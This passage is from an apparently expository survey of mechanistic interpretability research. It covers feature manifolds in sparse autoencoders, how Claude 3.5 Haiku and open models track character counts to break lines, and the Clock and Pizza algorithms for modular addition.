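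On average, the dictionaries did not capture the manifolds compactly. The explained variance, averaged over manifolds and dictionary designs, kept rising as features were added and levelled off only well beyond the ambient dimension, which is the pattern of dilution. Because this result is an average, some dictionary may still have captured a few manifolds well.

Features for years illustrate dilution. For each dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activity of the top ten features against the year to get a tuning curve for each feature. Many curves were smooth bumps over a limited range of years. But most dictionaries also had some features that peaked every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. In such a dictionary, 1987 might activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s.

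In a family like this, a last-digit feature covers many separate pieces of the curve rather than one continuous stretch. That would make sense if the years lie on a helix that turns once per decade, so that 1977, 1987 and 1997 sit above one another, and Bhalla and colleagues do describe the years as a helix. A researcher who saw only the feature's example texts would label it "years ending in 7", which is correct but doesn't suggest that the feature is part of a curve.

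The same difficulty arises with temperature. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the labels of two features from opposite ends of the temperature curve. One is "Cold weather and its effects", and the other concerns extreme heat. Neither label indicates that the two features belong to the same temperature scale.

Individual features also vary between dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues found that feature directions agreed only weakly across dictionaries, and that feature activities on random text agreed little better. On the points of a single manifold, however, the activities agreed strongly. The dictionaries had divided the manifold differently but preserved the same positions along it. Some families are more stable. Gurnee and colleagues found about ten character-count features in dictionaries of several sizes.

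### Finding the family again

Features in the same family can point in very different directions, so grouping features by similar direction, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss a family. In the clock example, the features "twelve", "three", "six" and "nine" together make up the whole circle. Neighbors such as "twelve" and "three" are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero, the same as for two unrelated features. Opposites such as "twelve" and "six" have a similarity of −1.

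Grouping features by how often they fire together can put features in the same family when they don't share a manifold. A feature for months and a feature for years, for example, will often be active in the same text because dates contain both. Features that fire on nearly everything will seem related to every other feature.

Bhalla and colleagues deal with this by fitting an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. They record only whether each feature is on (*s* = 1) or off (*s* = −1), and model the probability of a whole pattern of features as

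*p*(*s*) ∝ exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* fires in general. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features, and it is zero exactly when the state of one gives no further information about the other once all the remaining features are known.

Suppose features A and B are each coupled to a third feature C with a strength of 1, but not to each other, and every *h* is zero. A and B will still have a correlation of 0.58 because both are coupled to C. Someone who grouped features by correlation would group A with B. In the Ising model, *J* = 0 for that pair, and their correlation comes from their couplings to C.

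Bhalla and colleagues ignore the signs of the fitted couplings and use a standard algorithm to find communities of strongly linked features. They then apply principal component analysis to the activities within each community. If a few components explain most of the variance, the community probably represents a low-dimensional shape.

The signs of the couplings are then used as evidence of how the family represents its manifold. In capture, the features fire together at every point, so the couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, one feature's activity rules out the others, so the couplings are mostly negative. In dilution, the signs are mixed, because features that cover the same stretch of the manifold fire together and rule out those elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in the group, counting +1 for each positive coupling and −1 for each negative one.

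On the clock, neighbouring features such as "twelve" and "three" are both on at one and two o'clock, and both off in text that mentions no time. If mentions of time are rare, the four neighbouring pairs have positive couplings. The two opposite pairs never fire together, so their couplings are negative. The average sign is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, which is neither clearly positive nor close to zero. Non-negative features can cover a full circle only if some of them never fire together, so a closed loop will tend to look somewhat diluted by this measure even when its dictionary uses very few features.

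A more serious weakness of the method is that while capture and shattering produce clear communities, dilution often doesn't, and dilution is what Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. They call this kind of grouping a workaround and consider it unreliable because features that respond to several things at once blur the pattern of joint activity.

Their comparison of grouping measures was also very small. They took three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and used the known labels to pick the top three features for each. They then tested whether five similarity measures would sort the nine features into the right groups. Similarity of direction failed, and so did ordinary correlation. The Ising couplings did well, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does. This is decent evidence against grouping by direction, but it gives no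 reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

Bhalla and colleagues ran the whole procedure on one of the Llama dictionaries without using any labels, and it recovered the temperature, colour and political-bias manifolds. It also found one they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They present this manifold as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses, but report no test of whether the model uses it for anything.

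### Whether larger dictionaries would help

A dictionary with many more features may not fix this. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as an allocation problem in which each additional feature goes wherever it reduces the total loss most. If every concept had a single direction, the extra features would represent the next most common concepts. But a manifold can keep absorbing features, because dividing it into finer tiles reduces the loss a little further.

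Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept falls as *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with *n* features falls as *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, most new features go to common manifolds, and the number of concepts that a dictionary of *N* features finds grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

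Experiments on artificial shapes gave conflicting evidence. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss on the higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at ten thousand features. But when they also varied the intensity, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, one for each end of each axis, as in the clock's solution.

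The threshold in the encoder probably explains the difference. Suppose a feature fires when the activation's component along its direction exceeds 0.9. If the activation has an intensity of 1, the feature fires within 26 degrees of its direction. At an intensity of 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at 0.5 it never fires. A feature therefore can't cover only a narrow tile if the intensity varies.

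*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect splitting. If a manifold fills part of a *d*-dimensional space of directions, but only *k* features may be active on it at once, with *k* smaller than *d*, then the number of features needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((*d*−*k*)/*k*). With one active feature, halving the error takes about twice as many features on a circle and about four times as many on a sphere. Once *k* reaches *d*, this bound no longer grows as the error shrinks.

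They also show that the common penalty on the sum of the activities favours extra features even when the existing ones suffice. At half past one, the clock's "twelve" and "three" features each have activity 0.707, a total of 1.41. A feature pointing at half past one would need an activity of only 1. The proof uses the best possible activities for each input and keeps the intensity fixed, so it doesn't contradict the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found in trained encoders.

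Evidence from real networks doesn't settle whether a larger dictionary's extra features represent new concepts or finer tiles of manifolds that smaller dictionaries already cover. Very fine tiles would have nearly parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for such directions in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and found few. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours never fired on 250 million tokens. Near-duplicates were more common in a dictionary for the vision network InceptionV1, though these might be plain copies. The Llama results cover only two dictionary sizes, so they don't settle the question either.

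### Making the subspace the unit

Instead of reassembling a family after training, one can build dictionaries whose basic unit already has several dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks. Their starting point is the same sum of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues use. If each manifold switches on independently with a fixed probability, and its point is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball within its subspace, then the most probable reconstruction minimises

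½‖*x* − *zD*‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

Inside an active block, the coefficients can take any value, including negative ones, so a block of two directions can cover the whole clock. Rotating the axes within a block also leaves the penalty unchanged, which suits a circle because it has no natural axes.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations. One keeps the blocks with the largest coefficients, another also forces the directions within each block to be perpendicular, and the last shrinks every block and drops those that reach zero. On artificial sums of manifolds, all three recovered 93 to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with 53% for a standard autoencoder. This test favours blocks because the data were generated from the model that justifies using them.

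Results on real networks are more informative, but so far they cover only vision and image generation. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that most concepts in the vision model DINOv3 take up two to four dimensions, even when each block has room for sixteen. They also found that InceptionV1's separate curve-detector neurons read from one continuous block. One component of this block goes round once as a curve rotates through 360 degrees, and another goes round twice. The second component explains why some curve neurons respond again after only 180 degrees, a pattern that researchers had noticed years earlier and that a list of separate detectors didn't explain.

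Dalili and Mahdavi tried a similar design on two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B, a standard dictionary had 77 features that responded to the names of months, while theirs had eight groups, one of which contained the complete ring of months in calendar order. On GPT-2, their design reconstructed the activations less accurately than a standard dictionary with the same budget, so a researcher who used it would get a cleaner family but lose some of the information in the activations.

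Bilinear autoencoders instead replace the weighted sum behind each feature with a quadratic function, which multiplies pairs of entries in the activation (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*). Combining several such functions gives another quadratic function, and researchers can compute the subspace it depends on from its weights, without running any text through the model. For the clock, a suitable function is the sum of the squares of the two coordinates. At ten o'clock it equals 0.5² + 0.866² = 1, as it does at every other hour. The function therefore detects that an hour is present, but the researcher has to project the activation onto the plane to find out which one.

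Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate subspaces in a small Qwen model. Roughly half showed some nonlinear structure, such as an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year, though most concepts were mainly linear. The later work *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* makes combining features into groups part of the autoencoder's training. Across training runs that differed only in how strongly they enforced sparsity, individual features agreed by 15 to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity was similar. This matches what Bhalla and colleagues saw in ordinary dictionaries and suggests that explanations should refer to the subspace where possible, because another researcher may not find the same features.

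### From families to computations

These measurements support merging features in the grouped-node format, because a single feature often covers only a fragment of a manifold. They also show that a label such as "year" leaves out a lot, since a family of last-digit and decade features supports different predictions from a family of twenty-year tiles, even if both have that label.

There is much less causal evidence for families. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activation between the average points for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, its output changed smoothly. But they moved it along principal components of the activations and didn't alter the features of any family. Both studies of bilinear autoencoders leave causal tests to future work. The block method has more causal support, because its inventors generated images of different pretzels by moving within one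 block of an image generator.

Even a complete family describes only what one layer represents. Goodfire compares such geometry to a program's data structures and says researchers still need to know what operations the network performs on them. In the clock example, those operations would be listed in the table of sixteen interactions, which no single-layer dictionary contains.

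## A reverse-engineered case: how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Gurnee and colleagues followed one quantity through many layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, to learn how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They described the same computation as an attribution graph, as families of features, and as curves that rotate and line up, so this is the best single case for comparing these three formats.

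### The task

Emails, source code and scanned court rulings often have a maximum line width. A model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends, but its input is only a sequence of tokens, with no marks for the width or the position on the line. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the unfinished line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

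For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it gave newlines a high probability in the right places.

The transformation rule subtracts the character count from the line width to get the characters remaining, and breaks the line if the next word needs more than that. Here 50 − 42 = 8, and "aluminum" needs nine, including the space before it. Anyone who understands the task could write this rule without examining the model, but the attribution graph for the prompt added evidence that the model computes the intermediate quantities. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line excited features for the distance to the limit. Those features, together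 with features for the planned word "aluminum", excited features that predict a newline.

### Four descriptions of the character count

The graph showed two features active on the word "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and one for about 45 to 65. These ranges are loose, since the true count was 42. To find the other features in this family, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each feature's activity at every character count and looked for averages that varied strongly and smoothly with the count. They found ten such features in a dictionary of 10 million. Two of the ten are active at most character counts, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them.

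The second description is a subspace. The team averaged Haiku's residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. Activations on individual tokens scatter around the averages, so the 95% does not measure how much of a single activation the six dimensions explain.

The 150 averages, joined in order, form a twisting curve inside the subspace. This curve is the feature manifold, and it looks like a helix in the first three components. The point on the curve nearest to an activation gives the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the activation's projection into the subspace gives the model's confidence in that estimate. When the team rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

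Lastly, the team trained 150 probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, with one for each character count. Comparing their scores gives a probability for every count, with a typical error of about five characters. Each probe also responds weakly to some more distant counts. Theory predicts this pattern, called ringing, for a curve packed into few dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues used the features to get oriented, the subspace to intervene, the curve to explain how the model builds and uses the count, and the probes to read the weights of attention heads. The 150 averages amount to a parametrized family, but one given by a lookup table rather than a formula. Unlike the clock's sine and cosine, the table gives no activation for a count of 151.

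### Why a straight-line fit misleads

Judged by accuracy alone, a much simpler description with one straight direction also seems to be enough. After layer 1, a linear probe, which predicts the count as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, explained 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would be about five characters, the same as for the 150 separate probes.

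A linear probe fits well whenever some direction rises steadily with the count, whatever the curve does in other directions. On a helix, the probe can recover the position along the axis without using the turns. The model's next step depends on the turns, because an attention head can rotate a curve to compare two positions, whereas on a line it can only multiply them.

A single line would also have poor resolution. To keep 150 counts a fixed distance apart, the vectors for high counts would need to be much longer than those for low ones. Transformers rescale activations before using them, which removes most of the difference in length. After rescaling, a straight line covers at most 180 degrees of direction, so neighbouring counts would average at most about 1.2 degrees apart. A curve that bends through several dimensions can separate the counts while keeping their vectors similar in length.

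The linear probe can therefore read out the count, but it doesn't explain what the model does with the count. The team learned this from experience, having started the project with one-dimensional probes of this kind.

### From token lengths to a curve

Haiku must compute the character count from the lengths of the tokens. The model's average starting vectors for tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, lie roughly on a circle with an extra oscillation. A few features cover overlapping ranges of length for short, medium and long words, though some common tokens activate none of them. In the feature description, the model then accumulates these length features into features for the count, but this description doesn't include how the model does so.

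To find the method, Gurnee and colleagues examined the attention heads of the first two layers. They did not examine the MLPs because the heads' outputs affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs' outputs do. Each head in the first layer uses the previous newline as a reference point. The head puts its attention on that newline for the first *s* tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over up to *r* recent tokens until none is left on the newline.

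This pattern gives a rough estimate of the count, since a token averages about four characters. While the head attends to the newline, it contributes to an estimate of 4*s* characters. Once its attention has left the newline completely, the current token must be at least *s* + *r* tokens into the line, and the head contributes to an estimate of 4(*s* + *r*). For a head with *s* = 4 and *r* = 8, the two estimates are 16 and 48 characters. The head then raises the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

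Each of these heads writes along nearly a straight line in activation space, but their sum traces a curve. One head's output changes early in the line of text and another's changes later, so the sum moves first in one direction and then turns towards another. The heads in the second layer work similarly, but they also receive the first layer's already curved estimate and refine it. A count read from five heads in the first layer has an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads across both layers raises it to 0.97.

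Gurnee and colleagues called this the most complicated mechanism they studied. The geometry shows that the work takes many heads because no single head can supply enough curvature. But it doesn't reduce the mechanism to one simple operation, and a reader still needs to know each head's reference point and range.

The model appears to measure the line width in much the same way, using a partly different set of heads to count the characters between neighbouring newlines. It stores the result on the newline tokens. The team did not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest line, or an average that favours recent lines.

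### Sliding one curve onto another

At the current token, the model represents the current line's character count as a position on one curve, and at each newline it represents the line width as a position on another. To detect whether the line is nearly full, it has to compare the two positions.

The attribution graph traced this comparison to an attention head. The strongest pair of features in the head's matching step was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" on the newline and "the current character count is 35–50" on the current token. This pair shows that the head responds when a line of about 50 characters is nearly full. The graph provides no evidence that the same head would work on lines of 100 characters, where other features would be active.

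Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe directions for every count with those for every width, before and after passing them through the head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, a count was most similar to the equal width, but the cosine similarity never rose above about 0.25. In the head's space, it reached almost 1, and the best match for a count was a slightly larger width. The head therefore shifts one curve along the other by a small offset, which makes it attend to the newline just before the line is full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

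One offset works for every width the team plotted, from 40 to 150. The same alignment also works for other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars, because the matching step doesn't depend on which separator the head copies. Ringing produces some false similarity between distant positions, but the step that turns attention scores into weights suppresses it.

A single head of this kind, which the team calls a boundary head, isn't enough to determine how many characters remain. Its attention to the newline rises as the end of the line approaches and then falls again, so one such head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in sets of about three. In the set the team examined, the first head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20,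 and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve along which the character counts are evenly spaced. Two principal components capture 92% of the sum's variance.

### Deciding whether the word fits

Near the end of the network, the model has to combine the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the next word. The most influential feature in the attribution graph at this step is active when the next word would overrun the line. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two main inputs are a boundary feature and a feature for saying "aluminum". Other features have the opposite role. They are active when the next word only just fits, and they suppress the newline.

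To see how the model could build such a feature, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the network for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token. The averages for each quantity lay along a gently curved line, and the two lines were in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The residual stream is a sum, so if both quantities used the same direction, it would hold only their total, and 3 characters remaining with an 8-letter word would look the same as 8 remaining with a 3-letter word. When the directions are perpendicular, a later component can compute the difference between the two quantities, and one flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

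The team tested this boundary on real text and got an AUC of 0.91, which means that a randomly chosen place where a newline belongs scored higher than a randomly chosen place where it doesn't 91% of the time. That is a good result, but the boundary doesn't fully explain the decision. Some of the error comes from using only three dimensions and some from the model's wrong predictions of the next word. The team also labelled each position with the true next token, as though Haiku always predicted it correctly. They concede that this step must involve more than that, since many words consist of several tokens.

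They did rule out a more thorough strategy, in which the model takes the probability away from every word that is too long and gives it to the newline. If Haiku did this, its other predictions at the end of a line should resemble its predictions on the same text without newlines, but the two were quite different.

### Predictions

The team correctly predicted further boundary heads from the geometry. An attention head's output is a weighted average of its inputs after a linear map, so it can't be much more curved than those inputs. The rule "width minus count" and a node labelled "characters remaining" give no reason to expect a second head. The prediction was only qualitative, though, without the number of heads or their offsets, and the team reported it after the fact.

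Gurnee and colleagues also examined the counting heads on other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous newline attended instead to "@@", a delimiter from which it can make sense to count. The team expected that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count, and it did. In the "aluminum" prompt, the heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model failed to predict the next newline even though the length of the line was unchanged.

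They then inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Most pairs moderately lowered the newline's probability from its original 0.79 but left it the most likely token. A few had a large effect, and most of those were delimiters or fragments of code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the newline's probability more. The "@@" also misled the model when the team asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

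These insertions are strong evidence that the heads matter, because few people would have guessed the effect from the task alone. But they aren't evidence for describing the count as a curve rather than as a set of features. The idea for the experiment came from seeing that certain heads attend to "@@", which a researcher could have noticed without knowing that the count lies on a curve. The prediction was based on which components do the counting and what else they respond to.

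### Interventions

In the coarser intervention, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the count subspace at one early layer. This greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. For comparison, they also deleted random subspaces of the same size. Such an experiment can mislead if other features share the deleted dimensions. They think it is justified here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves less room for sharing.

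In the finer intervention, they changed the count on the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to a series of other values *c*. They took the activation *a*, subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for the new count:

*a*′ = *a* − μ₄₂ + μ_*c*

They did this at three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the count on "also" six characters behind the count on "called" so that the two were consistent. Altering activations only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They repeated both interventions later in the network, on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining. As before, deleting it mattered only for newlines, and substituting averages changed the newline prediction on the same prompt.

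This experiment needs both descriptions. The table of averages is used to choose which vector to add, and the rule is used to predict the result. The word "aluminum" and its full stop take ten characters, so they should fit once the count is 40 or less.

These substitutions test the subspaces and the averages, and the finer ones test them on a single prompt. They don't test the rotation, and the evidence for it comes from the heads' weights and from how each head responds to the number of characters remaining. They also don't show that the points between the averages matter, because every value the team inserted was a whole number of characters.

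### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that features and manifolds are dual descriptions of one object. The activities of the ten features specify the count, apart from reconstruction error, and so does a position on the curve. A boundary head's action can be described either as a table of interactions between features or as a continuous twist of the curve. They suggest that this duality will hold more generally, with the geometry giving a single parametrization of the whole structure and the features approximating it locally.

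Dual descriptions of the same computation may differ greatly in length. The team argues that discrete features give a true and understandable account that an automated method can find, but that they split the computation into many pieces. They call the extra work of reading such an account the complexity tax. A researcher who stops at the features understands the model in a needlessly complicated way. For a boundary head, as in the clock example, a description in terms of features requires a table of interactions, while a geometric one requires only two curves and an offset. The team adds that hierarchies of features or large-scale structure in the weights might reduce the tax where geometry doesn't.

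The argument is convincing for the boundary heads, but "duality" is too strong a word. The appendix describes three features that all respond to counts of about 20 to 45. One is active for every line width, another prefers wide lines, and the third prefers positions close to the end of the line. Together, they therefore carry information about line width that a curve with a single intrinsic coordinate leaves out. The averages used to compute the curve hide this information because each one pools tokens from lines of many widths. Some of the seemingly needless complexity in the features may be detail that the curve omits.

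The tax also covers only the effort of reading an explanation, not the effort of finding the geometry. Gurnee and colleagues say that finding it takes a lot of researcher time and is straightforward only for a known continuous variable. They first tried to work without features, by using probes and copying activations between runs, but made little progress. They didn't know that the line width and the character count were separate quantities, and some of their probes were for a mixture of the two. They also didn't expect the model to store the line width only on newline tokens. They corrected both mistakes using the attribution graph, and could then search for the curves directly.

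The features were also hard to check. The team finally told them apart using synthetic documents, where they could plot each feature's activity against an exact count. One family of features, for example, is active after a line has ended early and tracks how much space was left over. This helps the model because the next word must be too long to fit in that space. Someone skimming the examples would probably have labelled these features "newline". The labels in the attribution graph are therefore trustworthy mainly because of measurements that the graph doesn't show.

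### Open models

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's weights, so independent checks have to use other models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated much of the analysis on open models from five families. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the newlines, and looked for the count with linear probes at every layer.

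| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Layer with the best probe | R² of that probe | Variance of averages in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for the family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for the family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

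The stronger models have smooth curves ordered by position, much like Haiku's. Size alone doesn't explain which models can do the task, because the largest GPT-2 gets 19.7% of newlines right and the much smaller Pythia-410m gets 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the difference comes from how much formatted text the models saw in training.

The table also supports the warning about straight-line fits, since how well a straight line fits the count is a poor guide to how well the model uses it. The linear probe works much better on Pythia-160m than on Gemma-3-4B, yet Pythia-160m is much worse at predicting newlines than any of the Gemma-3 models.

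Two results differ from those for Haiku. Three components usually capture nearly all the variance, whereas Haiku needed six to reach 95%, and the best layer is never one of the first two. The test data may explain part of the difference, because every line had the same maximum width. The number of characters remaining was therefore always 150 minus the count, so a probe for one was also a probe for the other. In Haiku, the representation of characters remaining appears later than that of the count and has fewer dimensions. Some of these probes may therefore have found the characters remaining instead of the count, but only tests with several widths could show whether they did.

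Sinii and Balagansky also examined public sparse dictionaries for three of the models. The activity of many features rose and fell around one position in the line. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, peaked at about 62 characters. The peaks of the top 20 features in each dictionary covered almost the whole line. For Llama and Gemma-2-9B, the subspace spanned by the selected features reproduced the curve closely.

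The dictionaries came with feature labels that another language model had written after reading example texts. These labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in tracking position. Sinii and Balagansky don't say how often this happened, but Gurnee's team had the same problem when they read examples themselves. Anyone who built a grouped node by collecting features with "position" in their labels would miss part of the family.

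#### What the helix predicts in Llama

These measurements don't show whether the open models use their curves. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers deleted the three main components of the count at layer 5, the model's line breaks at a width of 150 missed the correct place by an average of 22.5 characters, up from 7.6. Deleting three random dimensions made no difference. This agrees with the ablation in Haiku.

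The evidence was weaker for the more specific claim that the curve is a helix. Todd and colleagues described the count with a formula that has one cosine, one sine and one steadily rising coordinate, and used probes to find the three matching directions. The helix fitted the activations well, explaining 69% of the variance among tokens with counts of 20 to 150. But deleting its three directions had little effect on lines of ordinary width, up to 150, and increased the error only on wider lines.

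The formula also failed to extrapolate. When the team included counts up to 300, the share of variance that the helix explained fell to 18%, because the curve doesn't make a second turn. Sinii and Balagansky had found that the curves in Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B all complete one turn in about 155 characters, just over the length of their test lines. Three different models are unlikely to share that number by chance, so the period most likely reflects the lines that the researchers chose rather than a constant inside the models.

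Todd and colleagues then added a small number of weights to the early layers and trained them only to bring the model's activations closer to an ideal helix, not to predict newlines. For line widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the newlines. The team sees this improvement as support for the geometric account.

Their control experiments weaken that reading for line breaks. Training the model so that a straight-line probe read the correct count reduced the miss to 7.9 characters, nearly as low as with the helix. Most of the gain therefore came from representing the right quantity more accurately, whatever the shape. The result doesn't show that Llama computes with a line, since the other dimensions were free to curve during training. When the team copied the improved helix coordinates from the trained model into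 the original, the miss fell only to 12.9 characters, so most of the benefit came from other changes that the training had caused.

#### The same alignment in other tasks

Later evidence supports the picture of two aligned curves better than it supports the helix. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence with a given number of words. They found three attention heads in one layer that read the target length from the prompt, each responding most strongly at a different distance from the end of the sentence. Their overlapping responses resemble those of Haiku's boundary heads.

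The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. In prompts with several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length on the delimiter that closes each string. In prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters, Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the delimiter activations with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24. The model then usually ended the next string at close to the shorter length. In the heads' matching step, target lengths and current positions lie on two similar curves. Two of the three heads match each length best with the equal position, while the third is skewed towards longer lengths. The ringing also appears in this case.

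The team ran probes built from these heads' outputs over a large collection of text to see where else the model uses the heads. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. The examples were hand-picked, so they show the variety of uses but not how common each is.

This supports the geometric format. A list of Haiku's features would be useless in Llama, which has different ones, but the researchers could look for the same geometry, two curves that match at an offset. They found the heads without a sparse dictionary, by copying activations and measuring the heads' outputs. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study and already knew what such a mechanism looks like, which may explain why they succeeded without features when the Haiku team had not. Because of this overlap, the Llama study was not an independent replication.

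### A task chosen because the model does it well

Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, and they suggest that this is why the structure in Haiku was so clear. This is a sensible research strategy, but it means we can't infer from this case how often such clear structure occurs. Line breaking is also unusually easy to measure. No program can compute how sarcastic or trustworthy a text is, but a short one can compute the true character count for any token, which fixes the intrinsic coordinate independently of the model.

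The claim that geometry reduces the complexity tax is an expert judgement. The people who judged the curves to be simpler had used the features to find them, and they knew both descriptions best. They also didn't test how well other people could use each description, for example by giving one group of readers the attribution graph and another the geometric picture, and asking both to predict what "@@" would do.

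Even within this task, the geometric description covers only the quantities that the model counts. Gurnee and colleagues left open how Haiku handles uncertainty about the count, documents whose width changes, and special cases such as footnotes and links. They relied on the feature graph alone for the semantic steps, including how Haiku chooses "aluminum" from a description of an element.

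## Reverse-engineered arithmetic: circles, helices and calendar questions

Gurnee and colleagues started from a behaviour, line breaking, and then found the curves the network uses for it. Research on arithmetic mostly happened in the opposite order. Researchers first found numbers, weekdays and months arranged on circles, and then had to work out how the networks use these circles, because networks with nearly identical ones can add in different ways.

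### Two ways to add on the same circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock with any number of hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could add pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

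The trained network places each number *a* on several circles, at the points

(cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), with *w* = 360° × *k*/113

where *k* is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. Five circles do most of the work. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their coordinates on each circle:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

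It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. On a single circle the second-highest score is 0.998, so the network adds the scores from all five circles to widen the gap. This procedure is now known as the Clock algorithm.

The evidence for this account is good. Nanda and colleagues found that the formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and that replacing them with the formula's scores slightly reduced the network's error. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all other frequencies improved it a little.

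The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. To see what happens without it, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had its attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both learned circles, but the network with fixed attention used another method, which the team named the Pizza algorithm.

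The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × ( cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) )

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The network then uses absolute values to double the angle, and the score for each candidate becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

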